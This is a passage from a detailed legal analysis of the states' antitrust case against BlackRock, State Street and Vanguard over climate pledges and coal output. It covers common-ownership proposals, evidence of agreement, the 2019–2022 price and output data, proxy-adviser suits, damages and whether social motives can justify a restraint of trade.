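Some academics think that Section 7 already applies to common ownership, even without misconduct. In *Horizontal Shareholding* (2016), Einer Elhauge of Harvard Law School argued that the section forbids shared holdings that are likely to raise prices in a concentrated market, even if the investors never communicate. In his view, institutions that vote and try to influence management are not passive enough for the exemption. He proposed that the agencies investigate markets where the MHHI is above 2,500 and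 shared owners account for more than 200 points of it. The earlier example of two firms with three funds and a founder each would easily meet both conditions.

SIFMA objects that readings like this leave the exemption with no function. Such readings would also make liability depend on the MHHI, whose weaknesses the airline dispute exposed. Elhauge partly addressed this problem by proposing the figures as a trigger for an investigation, not as proof of a violation.

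Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl proposed a simpler rule in *A Proposal to Limit the Anticompetitive Power of Institutional Investors* (2017). An investor with shares in more than one company in an oligopoly (an industry with only a few sellers) would be allowed to own no more than 1% of that industry. An investor could own more if it held shares in only one company in the industry. Stand-alone index funds could also exceed the cap if they stayed completely passive. The antitrust agencies would publish a list of the oligopolies, so investors would not have to work out which companies compete.

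The cap would be easier to follow than Elhauge's test, but it would force the largest managers to break up their holdings or give up stewardship in those industries. It would also lend little support to the states' broader claim. Hanawalt and Fitch note that the ordinary concentration index given in the complaint is only 522 for thermal coal, far below the merger guidelines' threshold for even a moderately concentrated market. The southern Powder River Basin, where the index is 2,409, is a more plausible target.

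Edward Rock and Daniel Rubinfeld proposed nearly the opposite in *Antitrust for Institutional Investors* (2018). They would protect any investor that owns less than 15% of a company, has no board seat and engages only in normal corporate governance. They were convinced that a limit on common ownership would make index funds much more expensive to run. Their rule would give fund managers much more certainty, though perhaps not in the coal case. According to the complaint, BlackRock owned 14–16% of each of six coal companies, close to the 15% limit. The parties would also still dispute whether voting against directors over emissions is normal governance.

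None of these proposals is law. The protective rule seems the better starting point while the evidence that ownership alone causes harm is mixed. But an investor should lose that protection if it encourages competing companies to produce less or charge more.

### Passivity under securities and merger-filing rules

Investors already have reasons to stay passive that are unrelated to harm to competition. US securities rules require anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report it. An investor that wants to influence control of the company must file the long Schedule 13D, which describes its plans, and keep it up to date. An investor without that purpose can normally file the shorter Schedule 13G, which saves a lot of work for a manager with large stakes in thousands of companies.

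In February 2025, SEC staff issued a warning about this choice of form. An investor that tells management its views and explains how they inform its votes can still use the short form. An investor that makes its support for directors depend on a specific change in environmental policy may not be able to. The test covers both the purpose and the effect of the investor's conduct, and the result depends on all the facts, as the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice noted in their coal statement.

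Under the merger-filing rules of the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a buyer must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before acquiring voting shares worth more than a set amount ($126.4 million in 2025), and then wait, usually for 30 days. A buyer that will hold no more than 10% of the company is exempt if it buys solely for investment, meaning that it does not intend to take part in basic business decisions. For some institutions, the limit is 15%. The rules usually count each fund separately, so a manager whose funds together own 14% of a company may never need to file.

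These tests resemble the Section 7 exemption but can lead to different results. A manager that threatens to vote against a director unless the company changes its pay policy could lose the short form without harming competition. A manager that encouraged two competitors to produce less, without threatening anyone, might keep the short form and still violate Section 7. SEC staff also said that an investor who cannot use the merger-filing exemption does not automatically lose the short form. Complying with one set of rules is useful evidence that an investor is passive, but it is not a defence to a claim under another.

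### The European approach

The European Commission reviews a share purchase as a merger only if it gives the buyer control, which includes decisive influence over the company's strategy. In 2014 it proposed reviewing some smaller stakes too, but later dropped the idea. It does consider common ownership when it assesses mergers. In its 2017 decision on the merger of Dow and DuPont, it found that the same large investors owned shares in the main agrochemical companies, and that ordinary concentration figures probably understated the lack of competition. The Commission can also punish what an owner does with a minority stake. In June 2025 it fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for agreeing not to hire each other's staff, exchanging sensitive information and dividing up markets. It found that Delivery Hero's minority stake in Glovo at the time had made the cartel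 easier to run, but added that owning part of a competitor is not illegal in itself. Delivery Hero was itself a competitor, so the case doesn't show how the Commission would treat a fund manager that owned shares in both.

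## When similar behaviour by investors counts as an agreement

The states' other federal antitrust claim, under Section 1, fails if BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard each decided separately to press coal companies about emissions. The states must prove what courts call "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", which can be a tacit understanding with no signed contract.

### Parallel conduct and plus factors

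Suppose a petrol station raises its price by five cents, and the station across the road does the same within the hour. The owners may have agreed this by phone, or the second owner may have read the sign opposite and seen no reason to stay cheaper. Lawyers call such similar behaviour parallel conduct. It is legal on its own, because businesses in the same market react to the same costs and customers, and to each other.

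Direct evidence, such as a recording of the two owners' phone call, refers explicitly to the agreement. If the evidence is circumstantial, the court has to infer the agreement, so the evidence must tend to rule out the possibility that each owner acted independently. Facts beyond the similar behaviour itself that can support this inference are called plus factors. They include a shared motive, opportunities to conspire, false explanations, the exchange of price information and a market with few sellers.

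Another plus factor, often the most telling, is conduct that would hurt a business if it acted alone. A station owner who raises the price steeply while a cheaper station is open across the road will lose customers unless the other station raises its price too. An owner who does it anyway may have known what the other owner would do.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough. The three managers argued that the coal complaint failed this test.

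### What the managers signed

NZAM's members promised a stewardship strategy "with a clear escalation and voting policy", consistent with net-zero emissions across all their assets by 2050 or sooner. Escalation means moving from talks with a company to stronger steps, such as voting against its directors. The networks behind NZAM also published a statement that they expected members to immediately end "all financial or other support" to companies expanding thermal coal. The managers kept billions of dollars of coal shares, so they evidently did not read this as an instruction to sell.

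CA100+ asked its members to seek three things from companies: lower emissions in line with the Paris Agreement, a board accountable for climate risk, and better disclosure. It based the disclosure request on the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international panel that set out what companies should tell investors about climate risk.

None of these commitments specifies a quantity of coal. The states argue that a coal company can only cut its emissions by mining less, and they quote a statement in a CA100+ guide for mining investors that under net zero "coal production declines towards zero". But the guide dates from 2023, three years after BlackRock and State Street joined CA100+ and after the period from 2019 to 2022 when the states say the harm occurred. It is therefore poor evidence of what the two managers thought they were committing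 to when they joined.

### How the court inferred an agreement

In their original complaint, the states called membership of the two initiatives "substantial evidence of a horizontal agreement", according to the Climate Litigation Database. They later argued that it was direct evidence, but Judge Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas disagreed. He reasoned that a manager that signs a public pledge makes a commitment to the public, not necessarily to the other signatories. The states had also conceded at the hearing that some signatories were not part of the alleged conspiracy, so a signature alone cannot show that a manager was part of it.

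That left circumstantial evidence, beginning with the three managers' parallel conduct. According to the order's description of the states' allegations, the managers acted in broadly similar ways but differed in many details.

| | BlackRock | State Street | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| NZAM | Joined in 2021 | Joined a few weeks later | Joined the same day as BlackRock |
| CA100+ | Announced joining in January 2020 | Announced joining in November 2020 | Never joined |
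| Public statements | Asked companies to set emissions targets | Said its sustainability scores would soon matter as much as credit ratings | Asked how coal companies set targets in line with the Paris Agreement |
| Votes on coal company directors | Opposed or withheld support from several | Opposed or withheld support from several | Announced a policy of opposing some directors over climate disclosure |
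| Meetings with coal companies | No routine meetings alleged | No routine meetings alleged | Met at least four companies |

Kernodle then relied on three plus factors. He inferred from the managers' pledges that they shared a moral motive to fight climate change. They also had an economic motive, because they had billions invested in coal companies that profited when prices rose, and because pressure from all three managers was more likely to work than pressure from one. The third factor was the states' allegation that the managers had agreed to make coal companies disclose information about future output, which can itself be evidence of an agreement to restrict output.

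He concluded that these facts together made an agreement plausible, but called it "a close call". He described the managers' membership of climate initiatives with the same goals as "strong evidence" of a common scheme, yet wrote that he was not suggesting that NZAM or CA100+ had been "the venue of an illegal agreement". These two statements are not easy to reconcile. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) draws attention to the second, which matters to the initiatives' other members. That caveat also leaves open when and where the three managers are supposed to have agreed. The states did not have to answer that question to get past a motion to dismiss, but a jury will probably expect them to.

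### The managers' answers

The managers replied that they had not acted in parallel at all. Vanguard never joined CA100+, and it says the states do not accuse it of voting against any coal directors. State Street described its role in the initiatives as limited. The managers also joined and left the initiatives at different times and did not always vote the same way on the same director.

Kernodle answered that anyone who knowingly joins a conspiracy is liable, however small their part, but that rule does not help to show that a conspiracy existed. He also cited rulings that a court can infer an agreement from conduct that is neither simultaneous nor identical, as long as the parties take similar actions towards the same goal. Differences in the managers' conduct therefore don't defeat the claim, but a jury could count them as evidence against an agreement. If the three had agreed to punish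 coal directors, they would probably have chosen mostly the same directors.

The managers also compared the initiatives to ordinary trade associations. Kernodle rejected the comparison, partly because the initiatives sought commitments from their members. The managers also pointed to their own statements that they would keep making decisions independently, in line with their duties to clients. Kernodle treated whether they had done so as a factual dispute for later. Anyone can write such a statement, so its value depends on how the managers actually reached their decisions. The statements would count for a good deal if each manager's records showed staff applying a published voting policy without asking what the other two managers planned to do.

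### Whether a shared moral motive proves too much

The moral motive is the weakest of the three plus factors. A shared motive usually suggests an agreement because the parties need each other to get what they want. The owners of the two petrol stations both want higher prices, but neither can charge much more while the other stays cheap. But an investor who thinks climate change is dangerous has a reason to vote against a coal director whether or not anyone else does. That belief explains why several investors would vote alike without an agreement.

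A shared moral aim also fails to distinguish the accused from other investors. Hundreds of investors signed the same pledges, presumably for similar reasons, and the states accept that some of them did not conspire. If such an aim counted for much, a church pension fund and a union pension fund that both opposed child labour, said so publicly and voted accordingly would already have supplied much of the evidence for a conspiracy. Kernodle did not go that far, since he relied on a combination of facts and on the size of the managers' stakes. Another judge could still give the same motive much less weight.

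The economic motive is better evidence, though the clients' stakes in companies that buy energy weaken it. The point about strength in numbers applies to almost any cause that people could pursue together. It shows that an agreement would have been useful to the managers, but not that they made one.

Kernodle did not rely on conduct that would have made no sense for a manager acting alone, but such conduct can greatly strengthen the evidence of an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 Supreme Court case that he cites on timing, a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight on each letter, and asked them to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The court inferred an agreement, partly because each distributor knew that the plan needed the others and risked losing business to them if it imposed the restrictions alone.

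A climate pledge resembles that letter in that each signatory can see who else has signed. But a manager loses almost nothing by voting alone against a coal director. Signing could also be in a manager's own financial interest, since some pension funds and other large clients wanted managers with climate commitments. To make the comparison work, the states would have to show that a manager did something costly only because it expected the other two to do the same.

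### Why the court refused the per se rule

Coal companies that agreed with each other to mine less would break the law per se. So would fund managers that agreed on the fees they charge savers, because they compete for savers' money. The states instead allege that three competing investors agreed to press companies in an industry where the investors sell nothing.

The managers called such a restraint "the first of its kind", and the states did not dispute this. Courts apply the per se rule only to types of agreement that they know well from experience, so Kernodle chose the rule of reason instead. The states must therefore prove that the agreement harmed competition or had the potential to.

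In the states' account, the coal companies are the targets of the conspiracy, and the states need not prove that any of them agreed to anything. It is therefore a little unfair of BlackRock to call the suit an "absurd theory that coal companies conspired with their shareholders", as quoted in Berman Tabacco's *Federal Judge Allows Multi-State Antitrust Action To Proceed Against BlackRock* (2025). If evidence emerged that the coal companies had used their shareholders to reach an understanding with each other, the case would look much more like an ordinary cartel case, and the states would have a better argument for the per se rule.

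### How emissions figures could reveal coal output

In a separate Section 1 claim, the states say the managers agreed to make coal companies disclose figures from which the companies could work out each other's plans. The violation would be the exchange of information itself, so the states could win this claim without proving an agreement to cut output. They would still have to prove that the managers agreed to demand the disclosures, and that the disclosures harmed or could have harmed competition.

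Courts worry most about information on the future. A company that knows its competitors' plans for next year, and not just their output last year, can judge how much output it can hold back without losing customers. Most of the cases concern prices, but the same reasoning applies to output. In 1921, the Supreme Court found that hardwood producers who shared production reports and forecasts could reach a "harmony" on prices without an explicit agreement.

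The states say CA100+ members asked coal companies for their planned thermal coal production and their "Scope 3, category 11" emissions. Category 11 covers emissions from customers' use of a company's products, which for a coal company come almost entirely from burning the coal it sells.

The second figure can reveal nearly as much as the first, because a ton of a given type of coal releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide. For coal from the Powder River Basin, it is about 1.7 metric tons. If a company reports 170 million metric tons of these emissions this year and announces a target of 136 million for 2030, anyone can divide both numbers by 1.7 and see that it expects to cut its sales from 100 million tons to 80 million. If every large producer publishes such a target, each can see, without contacting the others, that they plan to sell less, and has less reason to fear losing customers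 to them if it does the same.

Kernodle found this plausible, and the arithmetic is sound. It is less clear whether it would help anyone coordinate. Vanguard, for example, wanted coal companies to explain how thermal coal would remain relevant over 10, 20 and 30 years. Such an explanation would not help a competitor decide how much to mine next quarter. Listed coal companies already tend to publish sales forecasts for the coming year, because investors need them to value the shares. Vanguard gave much the same reason for its requests, saying they would help the market price securities accurately.

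The states also cite votes that BlackRock and State Street cast against directors because their companies had disclosed too little. Those votes may show pressure, but they also suggest that the companies had not yet published the information that was supposed to help them coordinate. The states need to show that the companies gave in, published figures about future output and used each other's figures when deciding how much to mine. The request for figures on planned production also comes from the 2023 guide, so it can hardly explain the fall in output before then.

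### What discovery would have to show

The states' claim only had to be plausible to avoid dismissal, but at trial they will need evidence that an agreement was more likely than independent action. The strongest evidence would be direct contact between the managers' stewardship teams about a coal company, such as an email in which one told another how it intended to vote. Minutes of a meeting at which they divided the companies among themselves would be nearly as strong, as would an internal memo recommending a vote only if the other two managers joined in.

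Contact alone would not be enough to prove an agreement. Staff from large managers meet at conferences and in working groups, and exchanging views about climate risk is not a promise to act. The states would have to link the contact to a decision, for instance by showing that a manager changed its planned vote after hearing from another.

Voting records could also help test whether the three managers coordinated. If large shareholders that never joined a climate initiative opposed the same coal directors for the same reasons, poor disclosure would explain the pattern better than a conspiracy. But if the three managers voted alike at American coal companies and followed different policies at companies with equally poor disclosure elsewhere, that would be hard to explain without some coordination. The documents Vanguard must hand over under its settlement should help with both comparisons.

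### Claims against proxy advisers

Enforcers are already using similar arguments elsewhere while the coal case continues. Their main new targets are the two largest proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2025), filed in state court on November 20, puts their combined market share at up to 97%. It accuses them of agreeing to sell the same politically slanted advice and of misleading customers about it.

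Florida infers the agreement much as the Texas-led states do. It cites similar voting policies, a market with two main sellers, and organisations that both firms joined or follow, including the PRI. It also alleges that the firms shared information about future actions, though the details are blacked out in the public version of the complaint. Florida further alleges conduct against a firm's own interest, a kind of plus factor that Kernodle did not use in the coal case. It argues that either adviser could have won customers by dropping environmental and social goals from its advice, yet neither did.

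Florida's legal theory is more conventional than the one in the coal case, because ISS and Glass Lewis compete directly in the product they allegedly agreed about. Florida therefore has more justification than the coal states had for calling the agreement illegal per se. But the facts look weaker. Florida calls the two firms' advice "borderline identical" in its complaint, but the policies it quotes have different thresholds. Glass Lewis flagged boards that were less than 30% gender diverse, while ISS opposed directors where a board had no women. On climate, Glass Lewis expected every company in the Russell 1000 index to disclose how its board oversaw the issue, while ISS's rule applied to companies with significant emissions. The two firms could have agreed on a general direction and left the details open, but selling to the same large investors would also make their advice more similar.

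No court has ruled on these accusations. In late August 2026, the Climate Litigation Database's *Office of the Attorney General v. Institutional Shareholder Services Inc* page listed nothing after the complaint. Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have also sued ISS, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026). Some of those suits rest on consumer protection law, which doesn't require an agreement between competitors. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly opened an investigation of both firms in November 2025, and a month later President Trump ordered several federal agencies to examine the industry.

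On August 5, 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it had no plans to challenge ISS. The letter had assumed that ISS would advise only on voting and corporate governance, but ISS now also sells consulting services to companies. The department linked its decision to the coal case, repeating that the protection for passive investors does not cover using shares in competitors to encourage lower output across a market. But it also said that an investor raises no competition concern by following a proxy adviser's recommendation. The second statement matters more to investors, since thousands of them receive the same advice and many will vote alike as a result.

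Regulators also want to know how closely clients follow the advice. ISS is fighting a subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission for millions of lines of data on its clients' votes, according to ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026). The data could reveal a great deal of parallel voting, but parallel votes, like matching petrol prices, do not prove an agreement without plus factors.

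### Investigations of climate organisations

In July 2025 Florida also subpoenaed CDP, which runs a system for reporting environmental data, and the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which assesses companies' plans for cutting emissions. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Investigation into Climate Cartel*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, says the state is investigating whether the two organisations coerced companies into disclosing proprietary data and paying for access. Crowell & Moring's *The Climate Cartel* (2025) reports that 23 Republican attorneys general sent SBTi a letter of concern in August.

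In January 2026, Florida announced that it and other states had warned Ceres, which helps to run CA100+, to stop what they called antitrust violations (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Leads Multistate Coalition Warning ‘Climate Cartel’ Ringleader, Ceres*, 2026).

Subpoenas and warning letters do not prove that there was an agreement, and the legal case against these organisations may be harder to make than the one against the fund managers. The organisations have no large shareholdings they could use to press a company, so a Section 1 claim would have to show that they organised an agreement among others or joined one. Their members have a more immediate worry. The coal states accept that some signatories of the climate initiatives did nothing wrong, but Morgan Lewis' *Antitrust Scrutiny of ESG Initiatives by State Attorneys General Heats Up* (2025) points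 out that the possible reach of the states' theory leaves members with many unanswered questions.

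## Whether coal competition was harmed and whether good motives count

An agreement among BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard would violate Section 1 only if it harmed competition in coal or had the potential to. The states' main evidence of harm is coal price and output figures from 2019 to 2022. Judge Kernodle accepted these figures as enough for the case to go ahead, but they have several possible explanations.

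### Coal prices and output from 2019 to 2022

The states say the average price of thermal coal rose by 25.5% between 2019 and 2022, while the coal companies in the suit cut their combined thermal coal output by 19.2%, according to the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. In the southern Powder River Basin, the price rose by 21.2% and the companies' output fell by 18.2%, while privately owned producers there raised their output by 6.1%.

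The fall in output matters as much as the rise in price. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not infer harm to competition from rising prices alone while output is expanding, because growing demand would explain both. If the price rises and output falls, supply has probably tightened, though the cause could be a strike or a flooded mine rather than a cartel.

The price increases are also smaller after inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 14% over the same three years. Unless the states' figures already allow for inflation, thermal coal became only about 10% more expensive relative to other goods, and coal from the southern Powder River Basin about 6%.

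### Starting in 2019 or 2020

The managers argue that the comparison should start in 2020. National production figures from S&P Global (2025), which cover coal for steelmaking as well as power stations, show how much the starting year affects the comparison.

| Year | US coal output (million short tons) | Change since 2019 | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 706.0 | – | – |
| 2020 | 535.6 | −24.1% | – |
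| 2021 | 577.7 | −18.2% | +7.9% |
| 2022 | 594.8 | −15.8% | +11.1% |

Coal output fell and prices rose when measured from 2019, which suggests a restriction. If the comparison starts in 2020 instead, both rose, a pattern the Supreme Court said growing demand could explain. The managers also noted that the states' own complaint shows output rising since 2021, according to PYMNTS.

The states answer that 2020 was abnormal because lockdowns cut energy demand, so 2019 is the last year of a well-functioning market. They are right that recovery from a pandemic is a poor test of whether anyone held output back. A company that could have raised its output by 30% but raised it by only 10% would still have restricted supply. Kernodle made the same point, and added that the managers had not claimed the companies were unable to reach their 2019 output in 2022. He left the choice of year for trial.

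But 2019 is a fair baseline only if output would otherwise have returned to that level, and coal was already in a long decline. US production peaked at 1.17 billion short tons in 2008, according to S&P Global's *Complex market factors glossed over in 11-state suit against coal investors* (2025). It then fell by an average of about 4.5% a year until 2019. Three more years at that rate would have brought it to about 615 million tons in 2022, only 3% above the actual figure. The old trend therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the national fall between 2019 and 2022, for which the pandemic and the investors are the rival explanations.

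Kernodle left open whether the argument from coal's long decline was right, but pointed out that it doesn't explain why prices rose so much in 2022 or why the companies didn't mine more to take advantage. Falling demand on its own should make coal cheaper. The original complaint, reproduced in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Texas et al. v. BlackRock, Inc. et al* (2024), relies on rising demand for electricity, but power companies can meet that demand with gas, wind or solar power instead of coal.

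### Railways, workers, exports and caution

S&P Global describes several obstacles that could have kept coal companies from responding to higher prices. The most serious was a shortage of trains in 2021 and 2022, when railways did not have enough workers. In a survey at an April 2022 industry conference, 92% of member companies said poor rail service had affected their coal transport. One producer reported that only 30% of its trains had arrived. Arch, one of the nine companies in the suit, said rail problems had pushed 5–10% of its output into later years.

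Mines had trouble hiring too. In July 2021, the head of Alliance Resource Partners, a listed producer that is not part of the suit, said negative headlines about coal were discouraging applicants. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European buyers short of gas bought more American thermal coal, which pushed up prices.

The rail shortage explains the low output better than it explains the high prices. S&P Global links a late-2021 price spike in the Powder River Basin to the rail problems, but that price is for coal loaded at the mine. A shortage of trains would normally leave unsold coal there, which should lower the price at the mine even as power stations paid more. Strong demand is a more likely cause of the spike.

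Coal companies also had reasons to be cautious. Several had gone bankrupt a few years earlier after borrowing to expand for demand that never came. Power companies were planning to close coal plants and hesitated to sign long contracts, so a mine that expanded for one good year could easily have lost money over the next ten.

Arch's chief executive, Paul Lang, ruled out expanding its thermal mines beyond what its existing equipment could do. He told investors in April 2022, "It's not what our shareholders want," and also called expansion a poor investment. The states could cite the remark about shareholders as a sign of shareholder pressure. But Lang didn't say which shareholders he meant, and shareholders who had just seen a wave of bankruptcies had reason to oppose new spending even without a climate pledge.

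### A comparison that could isolate the investors' effect

The contrast between listed and private producers in the Powder River Basin is the states' best evidence, because both faced the same prices and many of the same problems. If the listed companies had also raised their output by 6.1%, they would have mined about 30% more in 2022 than they did. The states could argue that the investors caused this gap.

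It probably exaggerates that effect. Only three of the nine companies mine in the southern Powder River Basin, as Hanawalt and Fitch point out, so one company's decision could change the result a good deal. Hanawalt and Fitch also argue that listed companies face more regulatory scrutiny, reputational damage and pressure from shareholder campaigns than private ones. Pressure from shareholder campaigns is close to what the states allege, but the campaigns need not have involved the Big Three. The private producers may also have started from an unusually low point, because one of them, Blackjewel, went bankrupt in July 2019 and shut two large Wyoming mines for more than three months.

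The contrast looks much weaker nationally. The companies in the suit have about 46% of the thermal coal market, so if their output fell by 19.2% and total US output fell by 15.8%, everyone else's fell by roughly 13%. This estimate is crude because the national total includes coal for steelmaking, but it suggests that producers with and without large Big Three stakes shared most of the decline.

The timing also weakens the states' case. The steepest fall, between 2019 and 2020, had begun by late 2019. Only BlackRock had joined either climate initiative before November 2020, so the managers' alleged agreement can hardly have caused the initial fall and could at most have slowed the recovery.

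A better test would follow individual mines before and after the managers' pledges, votes and meetings. It would compare mines that used the same railways and had similar contracts and debts, but whose owners had different shares of their stock held by the Big Three. Alliance is listed and so faces the same public scrutiny, which would make it a useful comparison if the three managers own little of it. The nine companies in the suit can also be compared with each other, because the managers hold about 8% and 11% of two of them but a quarter or more of each of the others. If the managers' influence came from their shares, those two companies should have held back production less.

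With so few companies, statistics alone may not show whether competition was harmed. Internal production plans could be more informative, especially if a company lowered its plan soon after meeting with one of the managers. The managers told the court that shareholders re-elected the directors whom BlackRock and State Street opposed, PYMNTS reported. Directors who keep their seats can still change their plans after a close vote.

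### Emissions targets and output limits

The states' account also depends on treating a cut in emissions as a cut in coal production. Hanawalt and Fitch say this confuses the product customers buy, coal, with its by-product, carbon dioxide. They add that a company can meet a net-zero target by paying for offsets, which are emissions cuts or removals elsewhere, while mining as much as before. Since it can buy offsets quickly, its target is also a poor guide to how much it will mine next year.

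Hanawalt and Fitch find support in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), which concerned a dental association's limits on its members' advertising. The Supreme Court said the output that mattered was dental care, not advertising. But the Court then asked whether the limits would reduce the amount of dental care. That is less helpful to Hanawalt and Fitch, because the equivalent question in the coal case is whether emissions targets reduce the amount of coal.

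The states answer that a coal company can realistically lower its emissions only by mining less. Hanawalt and Fitch object that the states cite no authority for this and ignore technology that captures carbon at power stations. They also note that attorneys general from 12 of the 13 states had praised President Trump's promotion of "clean coal", which is hard to reconcile with the states' argument that coal cannot be made cleaner.

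Whether an emissions target restricts coal output depends on which emissions it covers. A mining company can run cleaner trucks and capture methane from its mines without producing less coal. But most of the emissions come when customers burn the coal, and few power stations capture them. Similarly, if bakers agreed to halve the smoke from their ovens, and every loaf made the same amount of smoke, they would in effect be agreeing to bake half as much bread unless they could fit filters. The states therefore have the stronger argument when a target covers customers' emissions and doesn't allow offsets.

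It is less clear that the managers committed to such a target. Hanawalt and Fitch found that immediately ending support for coal expansion was one of five options under NZAM. Another was to restrict finance for coal power without carbon capture. The CA100+ measures that the states describe as requiring less coal were two of eighteen factors in a scoring system. These details weaken the claim that the pledges themselves limited output, though a manager could still have asked for more in a private meeting than it had promised in public.

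### Whether the profit and climate motives fit together

The states accuse the managers of wanting both less coal, for the sake of the climate, and higher profits from coal. Cutting output can serve both aims. In the earlier example, two competitors raised their joint profit from $1,800 to about $2,025 by cutting their total output from 60 units to 45. An owner who wanted money would have approved of that cut, and so would an owner who wanted less pollution.

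Profit-seeking investors and climate investors would disagree about further cuts. At 20 units, the two firms would earn only $1,400, less than before they cut anything. An investor seeking cartel profits wants production to stop falling at the most profitable level, while an investor committed to net zero wants it to keep falling. A profit-seeking investor might also welcome a new mine that could supply coal cheaply, but a climate investor would oppose almost any new mine.

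By the states' own figures, the companies could have profited, mainly by saving the cost of the coal they didn't mine. A 25.5% higher price on 19.2% less coal brings in only about 1% more revenue, and in the southern Powder River Basin revenue would have fallen by about 1%. Private producers who raised their output would have taken some of the gain and undone some of the climate benefit.

The states don't have to choose between a climate aim and a profit aim, since Kernodle thought either one gave the managers a motive to work together. But BlackRock and State Street explained their votes by citing climate disclosures and targets, which fits a climate motive much better than a plan to profit from scarcer coal. Evidence that a manager had calculated how much its coal shares would gain from lower output would make the profit motive more plausible.

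### Who can recover damages

Even if the states prove that the investors raised the price of coal, they must also show who lost money and how much. The dispute is now mostly about households, which buy coal only indirectly. In *Illinois Brick* (1977), the Supreme Court barred indirect buyers from recovering damages under federal antitrust law, partly because courts would otherwise have to work out how much of an overcharge each buyer in a chain had passed on to the next.

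The states replied in April 2026 that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for indirect buyers, and were doing so under their own antitrust laws, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026). That is a reasonable answer to *Illinois Brick*, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that states may allow these claims under state law. It also greatly narrows the dispute, because the two states together have only about five million people.

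BlackRock and State Street also argue that the harm is too remote. They say the chain from their investments to electricity bills runs through "multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties", MLex reports. For bills to rise, an investor would have to influence a coal company, the company would have to mine less, and coal prices would have to rise as a result. A power company would then have to pay the higher price instead of switching to gas, and a regulator or wholesale market would have to pass the cost on.

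The loss to each household could be small, which makes it hard to separate from the other things that affect an electricity bill. Suppose the price of coal rises by $3 a ton and a ton generates 1,700 kilowatt-hours. Fuel then costs less than 0.2 cents more per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, half of it from coal, would pay about 80 cents more a month.

Courts reached different results in two recent oil cases. In September 2026, a court dismissed Michigan's claim that oil companies had conspired to delay the energy transition, because it was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused energy overcharges, according to Drugmand's *Court Nixes Michigan’s Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (2026). But a federal judge in New Mexico let consumers, businesses and local governments pursue most of their claims that shale oil companies had agreed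 to slow production, as Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims* reports. The shale companies were accused of restricting their own output, so the causal chain is shorter than in the coal case. Still, the states in the coal case allege a cut in the output of a specific fuel, which is more direct than delaying a transition to other kinds of energy.

### What the Supreme Court has said about good motives

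If the states proved an agreement that made coal scarcer and more expensive, the managers could not defend it by showing that less coal was good for the climate. Kernodle wrote at the start of his ruling that antitrust law "does not yield to the prevailing social policy of the day", citing two Supreme Court decisions.

The older case, *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), blocked a merger between two of Philadelphia's largest banks. The banks argued that a bigger bank could compete with New York for large loans and would help the city's economy. The Court refused to weigh the "social or economic debits and credits" of a merger that lessened competition. It also held that a benefit in one market could not excuse harm in another.

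The Court applied similar reasoning to safety in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, saying that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. Without examining whether this was true, the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so competitors could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

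In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order that barred the NCAA from limiting the education-related benefits colleges could offer their athletes. The NCAA had asked for more lenient treatment because it pursued social goals such as education and amateur sport. The Court answered that those goals did not make a restraint of trade any less unlawful, and that an industry in need of special treatment should ask Congress for it.

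But the courts in *Alston* did consider whether fans prefer college sport because the players are amateurs. If they do, some limits on pay might preserve a distinct product and give viewers more choice, which counts as a benefit to competition under the rule of reason. The bakers' allergen label would also count, because it helps people choose bread. A cleaner climate does not count in a case about the coal market, because it benefits everyone, including people who never buy coal or electricity.

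The managers could instead argue that better climate disclosure helps investors value coal shares. That may count as a benefit to competition, but it is in the market for shares, not the market for coal. *Philadelphia National Bank* makes it doubtful that such a benefit could offset higher prices for coal buyers.

### Criticism of the rule

Critics object that the rule leaves out real costs. Suppose a ton of coal costs $12 to mine and is worth $20 to a power company that could otherwise burn natural gas. If an agreement keeps the coal in the ground, the buyer and seller together lose $8. Burning it would have released about 1.7 metric tons of carbon dioxide, which does $85 of damage at $50 a ton. Even if the natural gas burned instead emits half as much, other people gain about $42, which an antitrust court would leave out while counting the $8 loss.

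Christopher Leslie's *Achieving Efficiency Through Collusion* (1993) argued that companies accused of fixing prices should be able to defend themselves by showing that they had corrected a market failure. Amelia Miazad's *Prosocial Antitrust* (2022) criticised the law for discouraging companies and investors from working together on shared risks such as climate change. Hanawalt and Fitch add that a company may be at a disadvantage if it adopts costly clean technology before its rivals, and that joint action can remove this disadvantage. They list the European Union, Britain, Japan and several other places where competition authorities have endorsed some cooperation of this kind.

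The line between product quality and social benefit can also be hard to draw. Good brakes protect both the car's buyer and pedestrians. In 1993, a federal appeals court considered an agreement between MIT and the Ivy League universities to base financial aid only on need and not to outbid each other for talented students. The court told the trial judge to take seriously the argument that the agreement widened access for poorer students, which could count as either an improvement in the education market or a social benefit.

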